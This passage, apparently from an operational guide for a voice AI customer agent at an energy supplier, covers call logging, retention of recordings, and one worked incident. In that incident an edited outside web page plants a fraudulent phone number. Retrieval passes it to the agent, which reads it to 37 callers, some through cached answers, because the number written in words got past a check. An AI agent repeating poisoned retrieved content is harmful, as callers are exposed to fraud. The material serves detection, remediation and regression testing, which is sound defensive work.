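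| Passage identifiers | Which passages the model read, and which versions |
| Script version | Which approved wording the agent used, with its slot values |
| Cache entry | Which stored answer the agent reused |
| Tool calls | What the model requested, what the server did and what changed |
| Guardrail verdicts | Which checks passed or blocked the text, and when |
| Words actually played | What the caller heard before any interruption or block |

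The log should also record the versions of the model and its instructions. Vendors recommend similar records, and Sharma's list of evidence to keep for each failed test includes the audio, transcript, instruction version, tool trace and policy result.

Call recordings need little storage. At the telephone standard of 64 kbps, 40,000 minutes of calls a month take up about 38 GB with both sides recorded separately. Privacy is a better reason than storage to delete recordings, because they contain names, addresses and details of debts. Few staff should have access to them, and one-time codes and card numbers should never be logged.

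The supplier could keep most recordings and transcripts for 90 days, and keep them longer for calls that changed an account, subject to legal advice. It could keep passage and cache identifiers for a year, linked to the call and the account. The identifiers reveal less about a customer than a recording does, and staff would need them to find callers who may have heard a false answer months earlier. Any model that summarises or judges the logs will read what attackers said, so it should have no tools that can change anything.

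### A strange telephone number

One Monday morning, the supplier switches on call-monitoring software for the first time. After each call, the software transcribes the agent's side of the recording and checks every telephone number against the approved list. That morning, a customer with a prepayment meter asks whom to ring when her credit runs out, and the agent reads out a number ending in "double seven". The software finds no match for the number and alerts staff at 10:20. A member of staff listens to the recording and confirms that the agent gave that number.

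The check before speech had missed it because the text gave the number in words, and the software didn't recognise "double seven" as two digits. The log for that turn identifies the passage, which came from an outside advice site. A reviewer had approved a change to the page nine days earlier without noticing the number.

An engineer saves a copy of the changed page as evidence, then stops the search from returning anything from that site, since its other pages may have changed too. Until staff write a replacement, the agent says it can't confirm the answer and offers to transfer the call.

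The engineer uses the source field to find and delete two more passages, a summary in a help article, and two cached answers with their finished audio. She also searches every store for the number in digits and in words, in case a program copied the text without recording its source. In a new test call, the agent no longer gives the number.

Callers had asked about meter credit 60 times in those nine days. The search returned the passage in 48 of those calls, and the agent read out the number in 31 of those 48. Another six callers heard it from a cached answer, so the passage doesn't appear in the logs of their calls. Staff who searched the logs only for the passage would have contacted 17 callers who never heard the number and missed six who did.

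Staff ring the 37 affected callers on numbers already on record, warn them and ask whether they made a payment. They also report the fraudulent number to the telephone company. Random checks might have missed the problem, because a sample of 100 from the month's 10,000 calls would have had only a 31% chance of including at least one of the 37.

The engineer then corrects the number check and adds a regression test, which repeats a known failure to check that it hasn't come back. A tester puts a copy of the passage in the test knowledge base, replaces the fraudster's number with one that the supplier owns but that isn't on the approved list, and marks the source as approved so that the passage reaches the model. The test fails if the recording contains any number that isn't on the list. Other versions of the test give the number in digits, in single words and with "double" or "triple".

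This test needs far fewer calls than a search for unknown faults. The agent had read out the number in 65% of the calls in which the search returned the passage. If the fault persisted at that rate, the agent would avoid reading out the number in all of five independent calls only about 0.6% of the time. Five calls are few enough for the supplier to repeat before every change to the model, its instructions or the number check.
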